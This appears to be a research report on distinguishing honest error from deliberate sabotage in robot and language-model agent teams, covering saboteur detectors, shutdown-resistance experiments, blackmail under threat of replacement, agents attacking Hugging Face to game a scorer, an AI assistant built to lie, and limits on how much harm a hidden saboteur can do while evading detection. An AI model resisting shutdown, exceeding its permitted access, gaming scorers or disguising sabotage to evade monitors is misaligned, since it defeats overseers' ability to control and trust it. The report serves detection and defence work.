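Saboteurs now make up 9 of about 22 robots, or 41%, up from 6%. Ten flags in a row, with nothing changed between them, raised their share to only 15%.

The gain depends on changing one thing at a time. If the technician who fits the new scanner also updates D's mapping software and the problem goes away, D could have been either faulty or unskilled. D can also infer from almost any intervention that somebody is suspicious.

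### What each cause predicts

The table assumes that D has only one problem and that a saboteur doesn't realise B is testing it.

| Intervention | Faulty | Unskilled | Unconventional | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the sensor | Errors stop | No change | No change | No change |
| Make the task easier | No change | Fewer errors | No change | No change |
| State the convention outright | No change | No change | Errors stop | No change |
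| Clarify what the team wants and which instruction comes first | No change | Little change | Errors stop if D had understood the instructions differently | No change |
| Raise the stakes without making the task harder | No change | No change | No change | More errors |
| Give the same aisles to a second robot and tell D that only the second robot's reports will count | No change | No change | No change | Errors stop, because lying now brings only risk |

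The last row applies the counterfactual test of intent, so it can mislead B if an honest D also stops trying once its reports no longer count. The second robot can also help B tell an unskilled D from one with a dusty scanner. If it is new and the same model as D, it will repeat errors caused by lack of skill but not those caused by dust.

If a robot has two problems, fixing one will improve it only partly, so B should keep each change in place while it tries the next.

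### A saboteur that suspects a test

A saboteur that knows what B is doing can control how B diagnoses it. For example, it can start reporting truthfully when the technician fits the new scanner, so that B concludes that dust caused its earlier misreports. If half of the nine saboteurs fake a recovery at some stage, B clears them, and saboteurs make up only 26% of the robots that are still misreporting.

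A saboteur that fakes a recovery must give the team true reports for as long as it keeps up the act. To do harm again, it needs a new excuse. Once B has replaced the scanner, simplified the aisles and explained the code, a false report about an easy aisle has few innocent explanations left. These steps constrain even a saboteur that knows about them, because it can pass only by doing useful work. Announcing that today's parcels are urgent does not constrain it in this way, because it can keep its error rate unchanged while B is watching and wait for another urgent day.

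Secret checks also constrain a saboteur. Suppose B sends a second robot to one aisle in ten, chosen at random, without telling D. Each lie then has a 10% chance of being caught, and a saboteur that lies 20 times has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. It cannot lie only about unchecked aisles, because it does not know which those are. A secret check shows only that a report was false, so B needs one of the other interventions to find out why. Reversing the reading of a signal, as Bob did in Cat and Dog, is a test that also works best if the saboteur does not notice it.

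Language models can often detect when they are being tested. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising appeal by a nonprofit that studies AI agents, warns that behaviour becomes a less reliable sign of motive as models grow more aware of their situation. A model may behave well because it shares our values or because it has detected that it is being evaluated.

### Shutdown resistance and clearer instructions

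An intervention helped settle a dispute about motive that arose from one of Palisade's own experiments. Palisade gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation was that the model wanted to survive.

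Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They suspected that the model had been told both to finish the maths and to accept the shutdown, with no clear priority between the two. They built a similar environment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times per condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

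| Condition | Compliance |
| --- | --- |
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Instructions also say that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Unclarified instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

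The clarified instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, over 500 runs each. When the shutdown came after the task, both models complied every time.

With no failures in 1,000 runs, we can be 95% confident that Gemini's true failure rate in that condition was below about 0.3%. A strong drive to survive would probably have produced a higher rate, especially when the model had been told that it would be wiped. But a weak drive that gives way to clear instructions would fit the result just as well as no drive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this, and say only that the environment provides little evidence of self-preservation.

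Gemini's written reasoning supported this explanation. When it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it would write that it needed to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and 89% of those with one, it also questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This suspicion of a trick weakens the higher-stakes test, since a model that does not believe the threat has no reason to resist it.

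The clarified instructions changed the order of priority and also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. These attempts to obey had counted as resistance under the strict measure.

### Replies to the shutdown analysis

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but they did not completely eliminate the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their own environment and found it less effective than theirs. They point out that both versions greatly increased compliance, which is evidence against a strong drive to keep running, but they leave room for a mild preference.

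A small independent replication supports their result. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week project that ran o4-mini 100 times per condition in Palisade's environment. The model bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. With so few runs, the true rate under the DeepMind-style instructions could be as high as 3%. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance by a model controlling a robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

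The two groups disagree less about the cause than their headlines suggest. In *All Compute Is Food*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Palisade's director Jeffrey Ladish attributes the resistance to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than to a survival drive as such.

Much of the remaining argument is about how worrying a drive to complete tasks is. One reader of the Google DeepMind analysis argued that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a capable model will keep rediscovering this strategy. On this view, clear instructions outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful strategy in advance. One of the researchers replied that a goal that comes from the instructions is much safer than one the model carries from one situation to the next, because users can add constraints that override it. The reader thought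 this distinction mattered less, since a model that rediscovers the strategy in every new task would be about as risky.

Another reader objected that the original warning was fairly clear. The reader argued that someone taking a maths quiz would not hide their pen after being told to let go of it if anyone tried to take it. A member of the research team compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

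A third reader quoted a different experiment, run by Anthropic, whose results are the hardest to reconcile with the ambiguity explanation. Most of the models in it resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even when they had no explicit goal and the new model was said to have the same goals as the old one. Removing the conflict between goals therefore ended the harmful behaviour in the other experiment but not in this one. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

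Clearer instructions can also improve a real saboteur's behaviour, contrary to the simple prediction in the table. Xie and colleagues used prompts to turn members of language-model teams into covert saboteurs, then tried reminding suspects of their role and the task. This raised the teams' accuracy on programming problems by 2 to 4 percentage points. The extra conversation may have helped in other ways, but B should not clear D just because D improves after a reminder.

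### Messages and written reasoning

Sometimes nobody can rerun the situation, so investigators have to rely on what the agents wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records, and their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

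The agents had to retrieve secret data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. The attack could have been an attempt to steal the answers. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. It based this on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts including their private reasoning.

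Several findings fit this motive better than theft:

- The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up their message board, two days before the attack, so they already had the answers.
- They had read the paper that describes the exercises and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in any other way.
- Many were confident that their exercise was impossible, so they did not expect to find a legitimate solution to copy.
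- Attention to Hugging Face declined after the attack failed to turn up anything useful about the scorer, although many agents also stopped running at about the same time.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any transcript checks, and a calculated flag would have earned full marks. An observer who knew this but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why they went to so much trouble. Their messages and reasoning revealed the false belief that made the attack seem worthwhile.

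The attack was still not an honest mistake. METR found that the agents recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were inclined to help their peers. They seem to have intended the break-in as a means to a passing score, which makes them more like the proxy-seeking robot that slows B down to arrive first than like a saboteur that wants deliveries to fail.

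An agent's reasoning can also explain why it did nothing. A passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Its actions alone might have suggested that it had not noticed the attack.

METR was cautious about its conclusion on motive. The report says that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, and it gives several reasons for doubt:

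- The investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated. They could not, for example, tell it that the scorer ignored transcripts and see whether it still attacked.
- They could read only a small part of the material themselves and delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The other 5% or so of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that its analysts were deceiving it.
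- About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of actions. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to spot.

The agents seemed uninterested in faking their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR does not know why, but suggests that they may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. In this case, the agents' reasoning may therefore have been more trustworthy than their actions. But a saboteur that expected B to read its reasoning would have good cause to fake that as well as its actions.

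### Answers to questions

B can also question D. Xie and colleagues built a system called AgentXposed that combines a personality model with a method of police interrogation. It sees only what the agents say and publicly available information about their roles, and works in three stages:

1. A language model gives each agent a score from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, based on its role and early messages. The traits come from HEXACO, a model of human personality that includes honesty and humility.
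2. The system updates the scores as the agents work. If an agent's scores have moved by more than 1 point on average, the system starts asking questions.
3. It writes questions for each agent and adapts them to the answers, using indirect pressure modelled on the Reid technique, a structured way of interrogating suspects. It updates the scores again and identifies the saboteur by how far they have moved.

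Xie and colleagues tested the system on teams answering multiple-choice questions, with one covert saboteur in each attacked team. Precision is the share of accused agents that really were saboteurs, and recall is the share of saboteurs that the system accused. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), combines the two. In teams with a hierarchy, the results were:

| What the saboteur did | Precision | Recall | F1 |
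| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argued for a plausible but inferior answer | 83.8% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| Shifted the discussion to a different question | 78.9% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| Presented false information as accepted fact | 79.4% | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| Delayed the team with needless checks | 78.5% | 63.8% | 70.3% |

In teams without a leader, recall for the delaying saboteur fell to 56.3%. Saboteurs that did not try to hide were easier to find, with F1 scores above 89% in teams run by a coordinator. Replacing HEXACO with either of two other personality models lowered the scores.

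The comparison teams, which had no saboteur, got between 15% and 24% of these questions wrong, so loyal agents must sometimes have argued for wrong answers by mistake. But apart from the saboteur, all the agents were copies of the same model with ordinary roles. Xie and colleagues did not add an honest agent with a broken tool, unusually weak skills or an unfamiliar convention. The results therefore show that the system can often tell a saboteur from a competent agent that sometimes makes mistakes, but not whether it can tell a saboteur from an agent that makes them all the time.

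Precision would also fall if saboteurs were rarer. The first row of the table matches a test in which the system caught 62 of 80 saboteurs and accused 12 honest agents. If each team had four members, 5% of the honest agents were accused. If only 1% of agents were saboteurs, the same error rates would give a precision of 14%.

Another weakness is that the method relies on changes in behavior. A saboteur that behaves the same way from its first message gives the system a misleading baseline, and an honest agent that changes its mind under questioning may look inconsistent.

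### Internal activations

An agent can choose its words, but it has less control over its activations, the numbers inside the network that produces them. The activation-based detector in *When Agents Go Rogue*, called AcMAS and presented in July 2026, treats the activations in the network's last layer at the end of each response as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. It compares the direction of this arrow with the average direction in runs without an attack:

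divergence = 1 − cosine similarity to the normal average

Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. In an invented two-dimensional example, the normal average points along (1, 0). An agent whose activations point along (0.96, 0.28) has a divergence of 0.04, and one whose activations point along (0.6, 0.8) has a divergence of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector flags only the second agent. In practice, engineers use a separate set of examples to set a threshold that balances missed attacks against false alarms.

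AcMAS achieved an F1 score of 0.94 when the agents worked in coordinated rounds, compared with 0.72 for detectors that analyse the network of messages between agents. When each agent worked at its own pace, AcMAS scored 0.93 and the other detectors scored 0.38. AcMAS kept its F1 score between 0.92 and 0.97 across several open-source language models, in teams of 8 to 80 agents, with up to 40% of the agents under attack. These scores are much higher than AgentXposed's, but the two systems faced different attacks, and AcMAS needs access to the internals of each agent's model. B could use it on a teammate running an open model, but not on a stranger that only sends messages.

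The method labels every agent either normal or compromised, with no separate category for an honest but mistaken agent. If the runs used to compute the normal average include many honest errors, the detector may learn to treat such errors as normal. Otherwise, an agent that has honestly accepted false information could differ enough from the average to trigger an alarm.

According to the paper, when a compromised agent sends a message, the activations of the agents that receive it can drift too. An innocent agent that believes a saboteur's lie may therefore look compromised. To find out how often this leads to a false accusation, researchers could give honest agents false information and measure whether their activations end up closer to those of saboteurs or of well-informed colleagues.

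## How well observers tell error from sabotage in practice

In several experiments, people or language models have had to judge a harmful teammate, and some detectors have scored well. The meaning of a score depends on which innocent teammates the detector had to distinguish from the harmful one. For example, a rule that flags anyone who is wrong more than half the time would work well in a team of experts with one liar, but it might also flag an honest beginner.

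### An assistant that turned on its team

Musaffar and colleagues looked for adversarial intent in trivia games from an earlier experiment by an overlapping group of researchers. In that experiment, reported in *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 75 university students played in teams of three with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered a question on their own, saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points given to whoever was right.

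During the 10 helpful rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. During the 15 adversarial rounds, it decided when to lie using a model of how right and wrong answers would affect the team's trust. When it lied, it sided with the student who had been most accurate so far, as long as that student was wrong in that round. If all three students were right, it gave the right answer too.

The students noticed the change too late. Although they gave the assistant's answers fewer points as its failures mounted, their teams still scored less than the researchers had expected from the first 10 rounds. The drop was statistically significant when the assistant's model of trust had been trained on human data, but not when it used a simpler model based on psychological theory. Language models also scored worse under attack when they divided the points for the same recorded games.

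The game does not show whether the students thought the assistant was malicious or just bad at trivia, because either belief is a reason to give it fewer points.

In the detection study, Musaffar and colleagues gave language models records of the games and asked them directly to classify the intent behind the assistant's behaviour. The records contained the students' chat, everyone's answers and the points, but not the trivia questions. The researchers told the models in the prompt that a well-meaning assistant might be "sometimes wrong due to limitations", so the models had an innocent explanation for errors. Half of the 5-round and 10-round records came from the helpful phase, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

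| Rounds in each record | Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | o3 | 82.0% |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% |
| 10 | GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 51.2% |
| 5 | o3 | 82.4% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, no extra training | 50.0% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, trained on labelled examples | 82.6% |

Of the 50 ten-round records, o3 classified about 41 correctly. With so few records, its true accuracy on games like these could be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

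Models without extra training called every round normal when they had only one round to judge, so they made no false accusations but missed every attack. Musaffar and colleagues call this a benign bias and compare it to language models' tendency to agree too readily with people. Training GPT-4.1-mini on 50 labelled rounds produced the single-round detector mentioned earlier, which missed no attacks but had a false-positive rate of 17.8%.

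### What the trained model may have learned

A much simpler rule, flagging every wrong answer, would produce almost the same result. The assistant attacked in 260 of the 375 rounds when it was free to. If every attack was a wrong answer, the rule would catch them all. Its false alarms would come from the helpful phase, when the assistant was wrong by mistake a quarter of the time.

The researchers tested the trained model on 22 teams. These teams' games included 220 helpful rounds, and therefore about 55 honest mistakes. Of the 550 test rounds, roughly 320 contained no attack. The rule's false-positive rate would be about 55 / 320, or 17%, close to the trained model's 17.8%.

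The match could be a coincidence. The rule also requires the model to know the right answers, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it had them. It says the records left them out, but the printed prompt lists the correct option among the model's inputs. If the model was in effect flagging wrong answers, it had learned to detect errors, whether or not they were deliberate.

Counting errors should work on longer records too. An assistant that is wrong in 25% of rounds has only an 8% chance of making five or more mistakes in ten rounds. If every attack was a wrong answer, the attacker would be wrong in 69% of rounds and have a 95% chance of making that many. Accusing only assistants with five or more mistakes would then be right about 93% of the time, which is better than o3.

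The assistant lied more towards the end of the game, but this calculation assumes a steady rate of lying. The uneven rate would make the rule less accurate on records from earlier rounds. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that simple heuristics do not easily identify the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation unless the lies were very unevenly spread.

An honest assistant that is bad at trivia would be a harder test. Each question had four options, so an assistant that guessed would be wrong 75% of the time, slightly more often than the saboteur. The five-mistake rule would flag it as a saboteur in 98% of ten-round records. The below-chance test would flag neither, because a guesser is right 25% of the time, which is exactly chance, and the saboteur was right about 31% of the time.

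An observer could still tell the guesser from the saboteur by when each was wrong, because a guesser's answers do not depend on what the students think. The saboteur was right whenever all three students were right, and it tended to side with a mistaken student when the team was split. Some of the prompts described this strategy to the models. This pattern is less useful for telling a saboteur from an honest assistant with ordinary gaps in its knowledge, because such an assistant would also get the easy questions right and might choose the same tempting wrong answers as the students.

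### A unanimous vote against an innocent agent

Honest but clumsy agents did take part in an informal sabotage game in the AI Village, a public project in which language-model agents work together using their own computers and a shared group chat. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes how 12 agents built a role-playing game. Every day, each agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 had to sabotage the role-playing game that day by slipping in references to eggs without getting caught. The agents could call four meetings a day and vote to expel a suspect until the next day.

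On the first day, technical problems kept GPT-5 rather quiet, and the other agents became wary of it. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was so convinced of GPT-5's guilt that it claimed to have found an "EGG" pattern in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. All the other agents went along with this, and the vote was unanimous. GPT-5 had never been a saboteur, only a faulty teammate whose technical problems made it look suspicious.

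DeepSeek's method would incriminate almost anyone. If each pattern an accuser could look for has a 2% chance of appearing in an innocent script, an accuser who tries 100 patterns has an 87% chance of finding at least one. The unanimous vote added little evidence, because agents that simply follow an accuser contribute none of their own.

Other agents were clumsy without any technical problem. DeepSeek hallucinated a die roll, and Gemini 2.5 fumbled a code review. Tekofsky reports that more competent agents could mistake this kind of incompetence for sabotage. But clumsiness also exposed real saboteurs, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which announced its plan in the group chat. Only two saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, escaped detection. The agents had built filters that searched new code for words related to eggs, and Opus got past them by using a shape instead of a word.

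This anecdote gives no rate of false accusations, and the game's rules encouraged suspicion. With an ordinary six-sided die, a group of 12 would contain two saboteurs on an average day, so an accusation was much more likely to be right than it would be in a warehouse where saboteurs are rare. Still, the game shows that language models in a group can persuade each other to expel an innocent member on worthless evidence. The single-round detectors in the trivia study had the opposite bias, so we should not expect language models to be consistently too trusting or too suspicious.

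### Injected errors and malicious instructions

Huang, Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of corrupting a team member in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. In the first, software intercepted the agent's messages and, by default, put errors into a fifth of the lines. In the second, a language model rewrote the agent's own instructions to turn it into a "vicious agent" that made subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job. The researchers tried both on six team designs and four kinds of task: programming, maths, translation and judging which of two texts is better. The average scores, out of 100, were:

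| Model behind the agents | No corrupted agent | Errors injected into messages | Agent told to be malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.33 | 42.21 | 42.91 |
| GPT-4o | 67.50 | 56.22 | 49.28 |

With GPT-3.5, malicious instructions and injected errors did about the same damage. The researchers explain that agents told to be malicious gradually lost track of that instruction and corrected their mistakes when teammates asked them to. GPT-4o followed instructions better, and its saboteurs did more harm, lowering the score by 18 points, compared with 11 for injected errors. A team that had lost 11 or 12 points could not have told from the score alone whether the cause was sabotage or injected errors.

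How an agent responds to a complaint may be more informative. In one programming task, a teammate pointed out an injected error, and the agent whose message had been altered fixed it along with an older mistake of its own. In another example, a bug was falsely marked as fixed in a code comment, and all six team designs accepted the faulty code. A skilled saboteur may only claim to fix an error that an honest agent would try to fix. However, the GPT-3.5 saboteurs often made real corrections, so a correction does not prove that an agent is honest.

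Neither method reproduces honest incompetence. A language model wrote the injected errors under instructions to make lines wrong, and software spread them through the agent's messages regardless of what the agent found difficult. A weak programmer would make more mistakes on hard problems and might be unable to fix them when asked. The experiment also measured only damage and recovery, and no observer had to judge whether an agent was malicious.

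The study's defences did check for intent, but in a way that confuses it with error. The Challenger, the checking prompt discussed earlier, has no option for an honest mistake. A second defence, the Inspector, is an extra agent that checks every message for "deliberate errors", rewriting the message if it finds any and replying "safe" if it doesn't. An Inspector that followed this instruction literally would leave honest mistakes uncorrected.

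The models do not seem to have taken it literally. One programming team scored 76.2 without a corrupted agent:

| Type of corruption | Score without defences | Score with both defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent told to be malicious | 43.3 | 75.0 |
| Errors injected into messages | 40.9 | 73.8 |

The defences repaired injected errors almost as well as malicious ones, so the models were probably correcting whatever looked wrong. That is fine if the team uses the verdicts only to repair messages. But if it expels agents as saboteurs after too many "unsafe" verdicts, it could be expelling them for ordinary mistakes.

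A better prompt would have the observer first decide whether the message is wrong, then separately consider what might explain the error, with "cannot tell" as an allowed answer.

### Damage and good faith on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has used this kind of separation on a large scale. Volunteers make about 142,000 edits to the English edition every day, and volunteer patrollers look for bad ones to undo. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a service that scores edits automatically. One model estimates whether an edit is damaging, and another estimates whether the editor made it in good faith.

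The two scores came out of conversations with patrollers, who wanted to treat vandals very differently from people who had misunderstood a rule. Volunteers labelled sample edits for both damage and good faith, without seeing who had made them. A patroller can use the resulting scores to look for vandalism, for well-meant mistakes that call for a helpful reply, or for all damage.

Treating these cases alike had already harmed Wikipedia. When its popularity grew exponentially between 2005 and 2007, editors began to rely on automatic detection and standard warning messages. Halfaker and Geiger summarise research which found that, as a result, newcomers were treated more dismissively and impersonally, and the number of editors steadily declined. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and Better* (2015) explains that newcomers' first contributions could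 be removed without explanation because they had unwittingly broken one of the site's many rules. In this report's terms, these newcomers were unskilled or unconventional teammates, and some left because editors treated them much like vandals.

Even the simpler question of whether an edit is damaging is hard to answer automatically. A model tested on 19,445 edits to the English Wikipedia caught 412 of the 743 damaging ones, a recall of 55.5%. Its precision was 34%, so about two-thirds of the edits it flagged were not damaging. With a lower threshold, it caught 75% of damaging edits, but its precision fell to 23%.

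These figures are good enough to help patrollers, who could ignore 89% of edits at the lower threshold and check the rest themselves. They would be poor grounds for automatic punishment, because software that undid every flagged edit at that threshold would remove more than three good edits for each bad one.

The damage score also depends on who made the edit. In one example, Halfaker and Geiger changed only whether the editor had a registered account. The estimated probability that the same edit was damaging was 6.1% for a registered editor and 8.8% for an anonymous one. That gap may reflect a real difference between the two groups.

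Combining the two scores proved difficult. Halfak (2017), in *Lack of intersection between damaging & goodfaith for English Wikipedia*, a ticket on Wikimedia's bug tracker, looked into why a new tool could not find damaging edits by well-meaning newcomers. No edits met strict thresholds for both scores. Some met looser thresholds, and 19 of the 30 that Halfak checked were damaging. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 80%. The ticket does not report how many of those edits were really made in good faith.

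That number is uncertain because the labels record what volunteers believed about an editor's motives. In the trivia games, the researchers knew when the assistant was lying because they had programmed it. On Wikipedia, a perfect good-faith score would only mean that the model always agreed with the volunteers. If a vandal passed as a confused beginner, the volunteers would label the edit as well-meant, and the model would learn to do the same.

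Wikimedia has since begun to retire ORES. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop*, the old models still run on newer infrastructure, but the machine-learning team offers the Revert Risk models to replace both scores. Editors undo both vandalism and honest mistakes, so the risk that an edit will be undone does not show which of the two it is.

### Innocent causes missing from the tests

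Apart from ORES, the detectors that look for malice have mostly been tested on easy comparisons. AgentXposed, a questioning system by Xie and colleagues, was tested on picking out a saboteur among ordinary copies of the same model, and the activation-based detector was tested on telling agents under attack from agents in attack-free runs. Some power-grid classifiers do learn from both faults and attacks, but not from cases of weak skill or unfamiliar conventions.

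Recent benchmarks for teams of language models also treat these problems separately. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, a set of 275 recorded runs from five multi-agent systems. A detector must identify which of ten types of runtime fault occurred and where. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) focuses on malicious actions by teams that use software tools. We found no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that combines several of the four causes, though a more thorough search might find one.

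To test whether a detector can tell error from sabotage, researchers need teammates that do the same task and make errors at the same rate, some by accident and some on purpose. Merging a benchmark of faults with a benchmark of attacks would not be enough, because the recordings would come from different systems doing different tasks, and a detector could score well just by identifying the system.

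The trivia game could provide such a test. Alongside the saboteur, researchers could run three honest assistants, each adjusted to be wrong in about 69% of rounds:

- *Faulty*: it knows the answers, but a software error cuts off part of the question in most rounds.
- *Unskilled*: it receives the whole question but knows very little trivia.
- *Unconventional*: it knows the answers, but in most rounds it numbers the options from the bottom of the list instead of the top.

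Observers would choose among the four causes or answer "cannot tell". The researchers should then report how often observers mistook each cause for each of the others.

The test would also need many more teams. If observers watched 25 teams with an unskilled assistant and never accused it of sabotage, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 11%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 teams with no false accusations. Researchers could not save effort by changing the assistant's answers in the existing records, because the students' chat and points were responses to the original answers.

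## What a team can do when a saboteur imitates honest error

A saboteur who can pass for a bad worker doesn't need to break anything. The *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944) applied this idea to war. It was written by the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency of the United States, which wanted ordinary people in enemy countries to disrupt their workplaces. The CIA's *The Art of Simple Sabotage* (2019), a short history of the manual, sums up the plan as "teaching people to do their jobs badly". The OSS's director, William Donovan, had parts of the manual declassified and spread them through pamphlets, radio broadcasts and personal contact.

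A saboteur who imitates honest error is hard to accuse because plenty of loyal workers make mistakes too. But to keep up the disguise, the saboteur can't do much more damage than an honest bad worker does, and we can calculate how much more.

### The most harm a hidden saboteur can do

Let D be a saboteur that imitates one kind of honest but flawed robot, such as one with a dusty scanner. Each step B sees D take multiplies the likelihood ratio of sabotage to a dusty scanner by some factor. The average logarithm of that factor, when D is a saboteur, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step. If the divergence is zero, B can't tell from watching D whether it is a saboteur or has a dusty scanner.

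Suppose D keeps the divergence to 0.0005 per step, whatever has happened before, and B watches for 100 steps.

1. Divergences add up over time, so the total is at most 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05.
2. The total-variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two explanations give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits it to √(divergence / 2), which here is √0.025, or about 0.16.
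3. Scale the team's return so that it always lies between 0 and 1. For any level of return, the probability of exceeding that level differs by at most 0.16 between the two explanations. The expected return is the average of these probabilities over all levels, so D can lower it by at most 0.16.
4. "The test flags D" is also an event, so the test flags saboteurs at most 0.16 more often than it flags honest robots with dusty scanners. Its false-alarm rate and its miss rate therefore sum to at least 0.84.

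Any test that uses the same record and flags 5% of the honest dusty robots can catch at most 21% of these saboteurs.

Control engineers use the same sum of the two error probabilities to define a hidden attack. Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, call an attack *ε*-stealthy if no detector can bring that sum below 1 − *ε*. They apply the limit to the whole attack instead of to each step, because small divergences add up over many steps and may eventually expose the attacker.

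In our example, the limit on return becomes 0.5 after 1,000 steps and reaches 1 after 4,000, when Pinsker's inequality no longer rules anything out. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) uses another inequality, which limits the distance to √(1 − e^(−divergence)). This limit is looser after 100 steps, at 0.22, but is still below 1 after 4,000, at 0.93.

### More tolerance, more room

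A divergence of 0.0005 allows very few extra errors. If a dusty robot misreports 10% of aisles, D can misreport just under 11%, or about one more in every 100. The number depends on how often honest robots err:

| Honest robot's error rate | Saboteur's error rate at a divergence of 0.0005 | Extra errors per 100 reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 11.0% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 31.5% | 1.5 |

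*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) studies the same trade-off in machines that receive commands over a network. Random noise helps the attacker there too, because tampering with signals can stay within the range of uncertainty the controller already accepts.

D can do most of its harm through errors that don't diverge from the flawed robot's behavior at all. The 0.16 limits only the harm beyond what that robot would have done. Suppose the team's expected return is 0.9 with a competent fourth member and 0.7 with a dusty one that the team is willing to keep. D can lower the return to 0.7 by copying the dusty robot exactly, and no test will ever tell them apart. If D also does the additional 0.16 of harm, the return falls to about 0.54, with more than half of the total loss coming from errors the team had decided to tolerate.

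Cleaning the scanners therefore protects the team against sabotage as well as dust. If every honest robot in the fleet achieves 0.85, a saboteur with the same allowance can't push the return below about 0.69. Limiting D's influence also helps. If D's reports can change the return by at most 0.2, D's extra harm is at most 0.16 × 0.2, or about 0.03.

Watching for longer also helps the team, though the benefit grows slowly. To stay equally well hidden over 100 times as many reports, a saboteur can make only about ten times as many extra errors in total, so its extra error rate must fall to about a tenth of what it was.

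If D doesn't reduce its rate, B will notice in the end, but the wait may be long. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, consider an attacker that secretly changes an agent's actions. They use a known result that the delay before detection is at least roughly

log(average time between false alarms) / divergence per step

when false alarms are rare. If B accepts one false alarm per million reports, the delay at a divergence of 0.0005 is about 13.8 / 0.0005, or 28,000 reports. A saboteur that adds one false report per hundred would have added nearly 280 by then. CUSUM, the running total that resets at zero, comes close to this limit, but only if B knows what the sabotage would look like.

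### Harm that the record does not contain

The limit on harm has a condition that is easy to overlook. B's record must include everything that determines the team's return.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which it doesn't. The world starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim observes the state, picks one of two actions, and earns a reward that depends on both. Without an attack, its expected return is 1.

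An attacker that always shows the victim the wrong state reduces this to 0. But the victim then sees the first state two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, which can give the attacker away. A more careful attacker always lies about the first state but lies about the second only half the time. The victim then sees the first state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack, but its expected return still falls to 1/6.

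The victim has lost five-sixths of its return, even though the divergence in what it observes is zero. It doesn't notice the loss because it calculates its own reward from the false observations.

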